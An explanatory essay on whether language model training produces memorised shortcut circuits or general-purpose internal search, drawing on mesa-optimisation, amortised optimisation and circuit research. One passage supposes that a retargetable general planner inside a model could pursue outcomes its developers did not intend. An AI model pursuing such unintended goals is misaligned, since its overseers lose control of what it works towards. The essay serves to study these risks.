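# Whether Language Model Training Selects Memorised Shortcuts or General-Purpose Reasoning

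## What training selects, and the terms of the question

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. Engineers choose the network's layout, the training text and the measure of success, but not the method by which the finished network arrives at its answers. Several different methods may do equally well on the training text. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce a large stock of quick, specialised responses or a smaller number of general procedures that work out each answer afresh.

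Suppose a model must give directions between addresses in a town, many thousands of times. It could store routes, such as the list of turns from the station to the hospital. It could learn heuristics, which are simple rules that work in a limited range of cases, such as heading for the river and then following the main road. Or it could store the map and search it each time someone asks. All three may produce identical directions for common journeys, but they differ in how much they store, how much work they do for each request, and what happens when a bridge closes.

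### Gradient descent as selection

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss. In the first phase, the network processes a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. Confident correct predictions therefore cost almost nothing and confident wrong ones cost a lot. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

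*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* is the full list of weights, ∇*L*(*w*) is the list of slopes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A training run repeats this step on one batch of text after another.

Networks learn methods and procedures, although the rule does not refer to them, because accurate prediction often requires computation. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the example on its Alignment Science Blog of a document that contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A network that can multiply will predict the remaining lines better than one that cannot, so weight changes that move a network towards being able to multiply also reduce the loss.

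A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation. The nodes are components or internal representations, and the edges are the information that flows between them. One of the survey's examples is a pair of attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Together, the two heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. Each component adds its output to a shared running total, so two circuits can contribute to the same answer, and a network can have more than one method for finding the hospital.

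"Selects" is a loose word for what happens to these circuits, because gradient descent adjusts a single network and never compares finished circuits, whereas evolution tries many variant organisms and keeps those that reproduce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) offers a definition that doesn't require a population of rivals: training selects a pattern of computation when that pattern gains influence, meaning that the model's actions come to depend on it more across many contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris had reinforcement learning (training by reward) in mind, but the definition also applies to prediction. If a stored-route circuit and a map-searching circuit both make the correct turn more likely, one update can strengthen both. But if the stored route already gives the correct turn with near certainty, the loss on that example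 is close to zero, and little gradient is left to strengthen the map search.

Small steps also restrict what training can reach. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a local method such as gradient descent needs a path of roughly steady improvement to any solution it reaches. Half of a map-searching circuit may find no routes, in which case there is no gradient towards building the other half.

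### The forward pass and its fixed depth

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and produces a probability for each possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, the text passes through a fixed series of layers. Each layer first moves information between positions in the text and then transforms the information at each position. Activity flows only from lower layers to higher ones. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a result that emerges in a high layer is therefore unavailable to the layers below it.

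The serial depth of a calculation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. An ordinary computer program can repeat a loop as often as a problem requires, but a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each step that depends on an earlier one needs a later layer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve inherently sequential problems of unlimited length, such as working out whether two points in a network are connected. A model can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) counts as genuine extra serial computation. Without written reasoning, the whole calculation has to fit into one pass, as *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) notes.

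Every town is finite, though, and a transformer's practical limit can be fairly high. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether any path connects two junctions in an abstract graph, which can be read as a street plan. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can answer perfectly as long as connected junctions lie at most 3^*L* steps apart, and that, with non-negative weights, it cannot do so beyond that distance. Each added layer triples the distance, so two layers cover nine steps and three cover 27. The simplified models they trained were reliable only up to those distances.

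Their experiments also include a case of training selecting one circuit over another. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random street plans of 20 junctions was almost perfect on new plans of the same kind. But when the plans consisted of two separate chains of ten junctions, it got almost none entirely right, even though no path in them is longer than nine steps.

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analysed the simplified model and found that its weights split into two parts. One follows links outward from each junction, and the other counts the links at each junction and predicts that two junctions with many links are connected. When most training examples lay within the model's reach, gradient descent strengthened the link-following part and suppressed the counting part. When a large share lay beyond it, the counting part grew instead. Restricting the training data to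 plans within reach led both the simplified and the ordinary transformers to learn the exact algorithm. Because the training rule was the same throughout, the outcome depended on how well the data fit the network's depth. Real language models are far larger and learn from far messier data, so we can't infer from this result which kind of solution they will learn.

### Two things called memorising

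People use "memorising" both for storing examples and for storing the results of work, and the two have different consequences.

In the first case the model stores particular training examples. Training included the question "12 Mill Lane to the library" and its answer, so the model can reproduce that answer, but it can't answer the same question for 14 Mill Lane. A circuit that stores examples in this way is a memorising circuit, and it fails on anything new.

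In the second case, the model stores the result of a calculation it would otherwise have to repeat. Suppose hundreds of journeys run from the station over the old bridge to the market square. A circuit can produce this whole leg without working it out from the map each time. The circuit also helps with journeys that weren't in training, because a trip from the station to a new shop behind the square begins with the same leg.

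John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) describes a similar trick in route-planning software. A program planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle works on smaller problems, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, and can store the solutions for reuse. Wentworth expects this to speed up planning for a wide variety of goals in the same environment, because the same subproblems recur. Storage of this second kind generalises as long as the stored result stays true. If the council closes the old bridge, the stored leg is wrong for every journey that uses it, while a search of the updated map finds the detour.

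A shortcut circuit maps a recurring kind of input straight to the answer that a longer calculation would have produced. A memorising circuit is the extreme case, where the input is a single example or task. A shortcut circuit in this sense can be entirely correct and do exactly what the task requires, much as a cashier who knows that seven eights are 56 no longer needs to add them up. Machine-learning papers often use "shortcut" as a criticism, for a rule that exploits an accidental cue, and Ye and colleagues apply it to their counting heuristic in that spirit.

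### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), puts the contrast between searching and storing in more exact terms. Direct optimisation looks for a good answer when the problem arrives. If *x* is a request for directions and *U*(*r*, *x*) is the score of a route *r*, a direct optimiser computes

*r*\* = argmax over *r* of *U*(*r*, *x*)

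for that particular request, as well as its time and computing power allow. The classic examples are planning programs that build a tree of possible moves on the spot and look for the best branch.

Amortised optimisation does the heavy computation in advance. Training takes a collection of problems with good solutions and fits a function *f* whose output *f*(*x*) is close to the right answer across the collection. Each new request then needs only one evaluation of *f*. The method is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

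In Millidge's account, an amortised system can handle a novel problem to the extent that its learned function generalises from the solutions it was fitted to. It therefore depends heavily on data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortised player would have to train on millions of games. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, but an amortised one would still find only the best estimate that its training data support.

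On this account, almost all contemporary machine learning is amortised, including language models, because a forward pass maps an input directly to an output. Systems that combine learned functions with search are common where planning helps. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is built around a search guided by learned estimates of good moves and positions. A less visible mixture is a learned function that runs a search of its own, which may be the best way to get good answers on some problems.

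### Mesa-optimisers and the word "search"

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned function of that kind. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective the system itself represents. The training process fits this description, and they call it the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is also an optimiser.

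The definition concerns internal structure, so good results alone do not satisfy it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle effectively but does not search for anything. The person who designed the cap did the searching. Similarly, two models could give identical directions to the hospital while only one was a mesa-optimiser.

How many networks qualify depends on what "search" means, and two writers on the online forum LessWrong used the word differently. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov uses it to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Vendrov's central examples are gradient descent and A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and the central counterexample is a thermostat.

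Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. The process may use any general technique. He thinks people seldom generate whole plans and throw out the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free slot in the calendar, then picks a store near where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later.

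Part of this disagreement is only about the meaning of "search". In the comments under Vendrov's post, he and Wentworth largely agree that skilled human problem-solvers work mostly on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and evaluate few complete solutions, perhaps a few dozen by Vendrov's estimate. Vendrov calls this "not very search-like", while Wentworth considers it an advanced form of general-purpose search.

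Vendrov also raised Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations directly, without examining alternatives. Wentworth's description appeared to count it as a search algorithm, which seemed strange to Vendrov. Another reader objected that even a lookup table would qualify. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

In the town example, both definitions count a program that lists many routes and keeps the shortest as searching, and both exclude a table of stored routes. They differ on a planner that first chooses which bridge to cross and then works out the routes to and from it. This planner is plainly searching by Wentworth's definition but barely searching by Vendrov's. Two researchers could find it inside a model, agree on exactly how it works, and still report opposite conclusions about whether the model searches.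 They could easily agree that the planner is a general procedure, because it works out answers for a wide class of journeys, including new ones.

Some disagreement remains once the word is set aside, chiefly over whether gradient descent favours compact programs. Vendrov replied to Wentworth's post that it had made him substantially more inclined to expect algorithms like A* inside trained networks, despite the computation they require, but he still rejected the argument from compactness.

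He also adopted a narrower term, "selection", from Abram Demski. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski divides optimisation into selection and control, and observes that the definition of a mesa-optimiser covers only selection. A thermostat is an example of control because it steers towards a target without comparing options. These terms have not settled the question, and *Searching for Search* (2022) contains the admission that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

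### Three positions and what hangs on them

The first position is that training replaces repeated calculation with shortcut circuits, because a forward pass has little computation to spare. Vendrov's post supports this position, and *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) develops it. The second is that a general procedure persists when training is sufficiently varied, because one compact procedure can serve many tasks. Hubinger and colleagues and Wentworth defend this position. The third is that trained models end up with both, and Millidge tentatively forecasts a "primarily amortized hybrid".

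Which of these is right affects how much goal-directed computation a trained model contains. Goal-directed computation represents an outcome, predicts the results of different actions, and chooses the actions that lead to that outcome. A program that searches a map for a route to the hospital does this on a small scale. It represents the hospital as the destination, predicts where each turn leads, and picks the turns that get there. A model that has memorised the route only retrieves a list of turns when given the word "hospital", and any comparison of routes happened during training. A thermostat isn't goal-directed in this sense either, because it has a target temperature but doesn't predict the effects of its actions.

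If shortcut circuits displace planning, a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations should mostly resemble its earlier behaviour, as Millidge argues for amortised systems, and the main danger is that it uses a stored response where it doesn't fit. A general planner of the kind Wentworth describes is retargetable, meaning the same machinery can be used for a new goal as readily as for an old one. It could work out how to reach outcomes that never appeared in training, including ones its developers did not intend.

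## The case that training turns repeated calculation into shortcuts

The loss measures how well a network predicts, whichever method it uses. Suppose a search of the map gives the same list of turns every time the training text includes a request for directions from the station to the hospital. A circuit that recalls that list directly then achieves the same loss as the search, so no training example favours either method.

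Language offers many such cases. To name the country where a famous bridge stands, a model could recall the bridge's city and then the city's country. It could also skip the city, because the bridge and the country often appear together in text. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) mentions such co-occurrence as a reason tests of factual reasoning may overstate a model's progress.

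Achieving the same loss as the full calculation makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't explain why training would select the shortcut. People who expect training to favour shortcuts usually point to the limited capacity of a forward pass or to how gradient descent assigns credit.

### Short programs are not always cheap

Vendrov's post is a reply to the argument that training favours search because a search program specifies good behaviour compactly. "Compact" here means having a short description length, which is the amount of information needed to specify a program and doesn't include running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. He thinks it is probably the shortest sorting program, but sorting a list of 30 items would take more than 10^32 shuffles on average.

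Vendrov writes that human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time is usually worth more than the computer's. He imagines, by contrast, a network that can perform at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answers within those limits. Computation used to generate and compare candidate routes is unavailable for a better direct rule, so the result may well be a loose collection of heuristics. Vendrov adds that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects in realistic settings.

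His example of what a system might achieve without search is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a level he describes as superhuman. The board-game program AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, but he thinks it very unlikely that AlphaStar evaluates many possibilities before it acts. The example therefore depends on a guess about how AlphaStar works internally.

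In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis that penalising running time during training will tend to produce models with useful heuristics computed in advance, leaving less for the finished model to do. A penalty on description length should instead favour mesa-optimisers. They also noted that developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which makes training the natural place for most of the optimisation. In a simple case such as tic-tac-toe, a few rules give perfect play, so a model gains nothing by searching.

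The same reasoning led them to a conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. Their intuition was that a circuit with pre-computed answers could do without the extra gates needed to compare options. They called the conjecture speculative, and even a proof wouldn't settle whether training produces mesa-optimisers, because gradient descent doesn't look for the smallest or shallowest circuit.

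The hypothesis also fits an ordinary transformer imperfectly. Hubinger and colleagues describe the forced end of a computation as an implicit penalty on time, but it works more like a limit. A forward pass takes equally long whether the network needs all of its layers or only a few, so a map search that easily fits within the available layers takes no extra time. The argument from time is therefore strongest for calculations that approach or exceed that limit.

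Space is a tighter constraint. A computer program stores the body of a loop once, but each layer of a conventional transformer has its own weights, so a procedure that repeats a step in ten successive layers needs ten copies of that step. This duplication removes part of the space saving that favours a general procedure.

Some newer designs restore the saving by passing the text through the same layers more than once, as *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* describes. This somewhat weakens the case for shortcuts in these looped models. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, and a version of ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, which gives 192 layer applications from 48 sets of weights. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) analyses a variant that repeats only a block of middle layers, a variable number of times. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping,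 but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

### Gradient descent compared with evolution

The argument about credit comes from a commenter on the 2026 post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, who wanted to explain why evolution produced a highly general learner, the human brain, while gradient descent seems to produce narrower circuits. Mutations arise at random, and natural selection acts on how an organism fares over its whole life. An adaptation that helps in many situations gives the organism an advantage each time it is used, so selection can favour a general ability even when it is not the best response to any one situation.

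Gradient descent, by contrast, builds each update from the changes that would help on individual training examples. According to the commenter, this favours local fixes and rules out finding by chance a change that looks second-best on each example but would help across many of them.

Hubinger and colleagues also note that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's design to be compressible. They contrast this with gradient descent, which sets each weight directly and so lacks this source of pressure.

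The commenter admitted that the theory was unpolished. Another reader replied that natural selection mostly produces narrow intelligences, and that humans are an outlier. The account of gradient descent is also incomplete. Training averages over examples, so a thousand different journeys can all push on a weight that helps with each of them, while a weight in a shortcut for one journey gets a push only when that journey comes up. A general circuit that already half works could therefore improve very quickly. Getting to that point is the bigger obstacle, because a half-built map search may not reduce the loss at all, whereas a shortcut begins to reduce it with its first useful association.

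### A lookup table made of circuits

The post applies these ideas to a whole language model. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be relentless optimisers, and the post tries to explain why they don't appear to be. It proposes that a language model is a very large collection of shallow circuits that overlap in the same weights, which researchers call superposition. These circuits correct one another's errors and can use one another's outputs as inputs. In this picture, some quick and highly parallel process selects the circuits to use for any given text. As support, the author observes that models facing hard problems often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to form a more complicated strategy.

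To estimate how shallow the circuits must be, the author counted the operations in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, whose internal vectors have 12,288 entries. A computer can add *n* numbers in about log₂ *n* rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs until one is left. Each large matrix multiplication therefore takes 13 or 14 rounds. GPT-3 has 96 layers with five of these multiplications in each, so the multiplications alone take between six and seven thousand rounds.

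Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated firmer figures for Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke the computation into operations on at most two numbers and measured the longest chain of operations between reading the text and producing a token. The chain is at most 4,490 operations long in the one-billion-parameter model and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter model. These are upper bounds because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

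Many of these thousands of steps go into adding up long lists of numbers within a layer, so the figures do not mean that Gemma 3 can make thousands of inferences in a row. By the same method, even a toy network with two hidden layers of four units has a depth of nine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning a series of actions with uncertain results. A network of limited depth could still make small plans, but they take this result to suggest that it would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass.

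The author's guess that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits is much less well supported. According to the post, the number of circuits grows faster than the network's width. *Circuits in Superposition 2* supports this, deriving a number proportional to the parameter count, which grows with the square of the width. But it also concludes that the circuits together must contain fewer parameters than the network does. A quadrillion circuits in a trillion-parameter model would therefore average less than a thousandth of a parameter each. If each circuit had 10,000 parameters, the model could hold at most a hundred million of them.

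This limit matters because a pure lookup table grows quickly as chains get longer. *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* gives an example of six elements that combine in pairs, where the order matters. A table for one combination has 36 entries, and a model can reuse it at every step. A single table for whole chains of six has 6⁶, or 46,656, entries.

Another reader pointed out that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can combine into arbitrary programs, so a model made of them could still carry out a general search. Others disputed the importance of the roughly ten-bit channel between one token and the next, because attention also lets later positions read far more than ten bits of earlier positions' internal results, provided those results come from lower layers. Two readers thought the account fitted people just as well, and another complained that the post draws sweeping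 conclusions from a vague model. The author concedes that written reasoning is a large gap in the account. It allows vastly more serial computation, and the author has not worked out how that changes the account.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes no claims about circuits, but proposes that a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should be a relatively better predictor of success for language models than for people. A standard illustration is chmess, which is chess with slightly altered rules. The prediction about rarity is easier to check than the number of circuits in a model, but it reveals less about mechanism. A general procedure that had received too little training would also fail on rare tasks, and "sufficiently similar" could be interpreted broadly enough to cover almost any success.

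### How far a calculation can shrink

A calculation can also be shortened without storing answers. One example is finding the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 contain five ones, so their parity is 1.

The step-by-step method keeps a running answer that starts at 0 and flips at every 1. Reading from left to right, the running answer goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, so the parity is 1. This takes eight steps, and each uses the result of the one before.

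Combining the bits in pairs, in a tree, is faster. Two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1, so the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 01 become 1, 0, 1 and 1. Pairing those results gives 1 and 0, and pairing once more gives 1. A network can process all the pairs in a round at the same time, so it needs only three sequential rounds.

Counting the ones is an even shorter method. The string contains five ones, and five is odd. A transformer can use attention to add up the ones across all positions, then convert the total to a parity in the second half of the same layer. The conversion needs a stored answer for each possible count from 0 to 8.

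| Method | Stages in sequence, 8 bits | Stages in sequence, 100 bits | What the network has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 8 | 100 | A rule for combining two bits (4 entries) |
| Tree | 3 | 7 | The same 4-entry rule |
| Counting | 2 | 2 | 9 entries for 8 bits, 101 for 100 bits |
| Complete table of answers | 1 | 1 | 256 entries for 8 bits, about 10^30 for 100 bits |

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that many calculations shrink in this way. They studied simple machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a limited number of states:

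*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the symbol at step *t*, *q*ₜ is the state after it, and δ is the update rule. Parity needs a machine with two states. They define a shortcut as a network that reproduces a machine's states and whose depth grows more slowly than the input length, *T*.

They proved that a shortcut with moderate width and depth proportional to log *T* always exists. The shortcut combines updates before the state is known. The effect of two symbols in a row is itself an update, so a network can pair updates in a tree just as it pairs bits. For a large class of machines, including parity, the depth does not need to grow with *T*. For the rest, a constant-depth solution of reasonable width would disprove a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

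Besides proving that shortcuts exist, Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 machines on sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, although training was unstable. The networks saw at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences, so they could not have succeeded by memorising whole sequences. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* reports a similar pattern for chains of *k* lookups. The task needs a number of layers proportional to log *k*, and trained transformers start to succeed at the same threshold.

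These experiments are good evidence that training compresses long calculations, but weaker evidence that it replaces them with stored answers. A tree that combines updates is correct for every input up to the length it can handle, so it is a general procedure with fewer sequential steps. Counting is in between, because the sum is general but the conversion table is stored.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these methods inside language models. In their task, which resembles a shell game, the model is given a series of shuffles of three or five objects and must predict the order after each shuffle. For most experiments, they took Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text, and trained it further on sequences of 100 shuffles. They then replaced internal activations to see which ones affected the answer, and tested which intermediate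 results they could read from each layer.

The tests showed no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Some models behaved as if they used a tree-like process. Others first worked out whether the shuffles so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a tree-like process to choose among the rest. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different methods. The tests can rule out methods but cannot show that a model follows either description exactly.

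Earlier training strongly affected which method the models learned. Pythia models already trained on text tended to learn the tree method, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the odd-or-even heuristic first. When Li and colleagues trained Pythia models to predict odd or even before the main task, the models consistently ended up with the method that uses this prediction. The tree models generally reached a lower loss and handled long sequences better. An easy heuristic can therefore persist in a network even when training could have produced a better method.

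### Where shortcuts break

The counting method relies on training to supply the right answer for each count. In a string of 100 random bits, the number of ones is almost always between 35 and 65. A count of 80 practically never comes up, so training doesn't teach the network whether to treat it as odd or even. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on parity fell as the proportion of ones moved away from the one half used in training, and that it also fell sharply on longer strings. A recurrent network, which carries its state from one symbol to the next, stayed perfect on both tests, as did a transformer trained to output intermediate states and attend mainly to recent states.

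Li and colleagues saw a similar drop. Their models were perfect up to about the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. In models with the odd-or-even heuristic, the odd-or-even part of the answer stayed correct on longer sequences than the full order did. The tree models had a cutoff too, so failure on long inputs doesn't by itself show that a model has stored its answers.

Shortcuts of this kind also appear in a frontier model. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which models follow a long chain of small calculations and give the final number without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Yet OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of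 two of GPT-4's.

Part of the explanation was that Astra could use statistical tricks to predict the results of some long but simple chains without doing every step. The tester then wrote new versions with operations such as swaps. Unlike multiplication and division, these operations can produce any value, which defeats the most obvious tricks. All the models scored lower, and Astra's lead shrank to roughly a factor of three. Even the swap version does not force a model to work step by step, because a network can combine swaps in a tree.

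### When the long route already works

Most of this evidence concerns networks that learned a shortcut from the start. Some versions of the position also predict that shortcuts will replace a general procedure the network already uses. That is harder to defend, because it isn't clear why training would develop a shortcut once the general procedure gives the right answer.

Suppose the search contributes *a* and the shortcut *b* to the network's score for the correct turn, and the resulting probability is

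*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*))

The slope of the loss, −log *p*, with respect to either circuit's contribution is −(1 − *p*). Both circuits therefore receive the same push, which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, regardless of which circuit made the model confident.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for an effect in which frequent features use up the gradient and slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, a network learned to classify altered pictures of cats and dogs by light intensity and failed to learn features such as whiskers, which were still present in the pictures. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect when a network learns one feature faster than the others. In the cat and dog experiment, a crude cue blocked a better one, but the mechanism works in either direction,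 so a general procedure that already works should also slow the learning of a later shortcut.

Training still has some tendency to form shortcuts when the step-by-step calculation makes errors. If a map search takes ten steps, and each step is right 99% of the time, the whole route is right only about 90% of the time. A stored route can give the right answer where the search fails, and it has more chances to do so on common journeys. This suggests that shortcuts should grow mainly where inputs are frequent and the step-by-step calculation is unreliable.

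Weight decay could take the process further, because it acts even when the loss is close to zero. It shrinks every weight a little at each step, so training keeps moving towards the combination of circuits that keeps the loss low with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the simplest case, each circuit's contribution is one adjustable weight multiplied by a fixed strength. If the shortcut has twice the strength of the search, the sum of squares for a given total is smallest when the shortcut supplies four fifths of that total. Weight decay can therefore make the model rely more on the shortcut and less on the search without changing its answers.

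That calculation assumes that the search is useful only for this one journey. If the network also uses the search's weights for hundreds of other journeys, it has to keep them anyway, and a separate shortcut requires additional weights.

The argument from competition for capacity has the same difficulty. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the errors in each circuit's output grow with the number of circuits active at once. A search that runs on every request could therefore disturb other computations, and training might weaken it on journeys where a simpler circuit is enough. But the search's weights become free for other uses only if the network no longer needs the search at all, and gradient descent does not favour a change because the space it frees might be useful later. A network trained on a small, fixed set of journeys may reach that point, but one that keeps receiving new addresses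 would lose accuracy without the search, so any shortcuts would have to exist alongside it.

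## The case that a general procedure is kept because it is useful everywhere

Language models train mostly on text they haven't seen before, so a stored answer to one question lowers the loss later only if that question, or one much like it, comes up again. A general procedure for working out answers lowers the loss wherever it applies.

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons why training might favour such a procedure, one based on program length and the other on the limited optimisation that training can devote to each task. They were writing about mesa-optimisers, but most of their reasoning applies to any general procedure.

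### One short program in place of many answers

The compression argument concerns tasks that require complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly all training methods to be biased towards simpler networks, which favours compact ways of producing that behaviour. Search is compact because the weights need to contain only a method for finding answers, while the details come from each problem.

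Their example is a network that has to output a path through a maze. At each junction the path goes left, right or straight on, so recording the choice takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A path with 2,000 junctions therefore takes about 3,200 bits. If a simple path-finding program fits into 250 characters of code, or 2,000 bits, it is shorter than the path, and it also solves every other maze. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

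The saving is greater in the town, even though the model has to store the map as well as the search procedure. If the town has 1,000 junctions with four streets at each, the map contains 2,000 stretches of street. A table that gives the next turn from every junction towards every other has 999,000 entries. Doubling the size of the town doubles the map but roughly quadruples the table.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour a general procedure most strongly where the details vary widely but the same broad strategy still works. Chess, Go and shogi each have a huge number of possible positions, and a tree search guided by heuristics plays all three well. At the other extreme, a network that learns random labels gains nothing from compression, because the labels have no pattern.

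In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, Hubinger said that the loss can't distinguish a network that searches from one full of heuristics, so the biases of the training process, such as a preference for simplicity, determine which one training produces. He guessed that most networks of the time did not search much. He thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was probably a collection of heuristics that training had selected because they helped it win.

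### Spreading effort over many situations

The diversity argument would hold even if training had no preference for short programs. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. Picking the best of 1,024 routes takes ten bits. They suppose that any given standard of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the trained network when it meets the problem. Their toy model asks which split gives the most bits per situation:

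*x*\* = argmax over *x* of (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

- *N* is the number of different situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour.
- *P* is the total optimisation that training applies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *x* is the optimisation that the trained network itself applies each time it meets a situation.
- *f*(*x*) is the part of *P* that training uses up in building a network capable of *x* bits of search.
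- *x*\* is the value of *x* that gives the largest total.

Training must divide the *P* − *f*(*x*) bits left for tuning the network's stored behaviour among all *N* situations, but the network applies all *x* bits from its search to whichever situation it is in.

Hubinger and colleagues leave *f* unspecified. For example, suppose the budget *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is 50*x*², so that building each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The total is then largest at *x* = *N*/100, provided that *f*(*x*) does not exceed *P*.

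| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Cost of building the search | Tuning per situation | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 999.95 | 1,000.05 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 14.1 | 10,000 | 0 | 14.1 | 1 |

With ten situations, training does almost all the optimisation in advance. With 1,000, half the budget goes into building the search, and the total per situation rises from 10 bits to 15, equivalent to choosing the best of about 33,000 options instead of the best of about 1,000. With 10,000 situations, the formula gives 100 bits of search, which would require a budget of 500,000. The actual budget limits *x* to about 14, but the network still does far better than the one bit per situation that tuning alone could provide.

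Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the pattern with evolution. Evolution determines almost all of a plant's behaviour and had to tune it for a wide range of conditions at once, so the behaviour stays simple. But humans can work out what to do in places none of their ancestors saw.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that situations share nothing. Suppose the 10,000 situations fall into 100 families, and one way of behaving works throughout each family. Tuning for one member of a family then helps all the others, so the relevant row of the table is the one for 100 situations, where search contributes 1 bit out of 100.5. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is vague for this reason. An environment might keep the same broad features while its details change at random, and the number of situations then depends on whether one distinguishes them by broad features or by details.

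They also assume that *f* does not depend on *N*, because they take optimisation to be the same general algorithm in any environment. In the discussion under the online version by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, a reader called this "blatantly false" for practical search, which relies on knowledge of its domain. For instance, finding the longest path through a network is easy if its one-way links never form a loop, but hard in general. The person who replied conceded that the difficulty of building a search would vary somewhat, but maintained that environments differ mainly in how much optimisation they require. The reader had the opposite intuition, and neither offered evidence.

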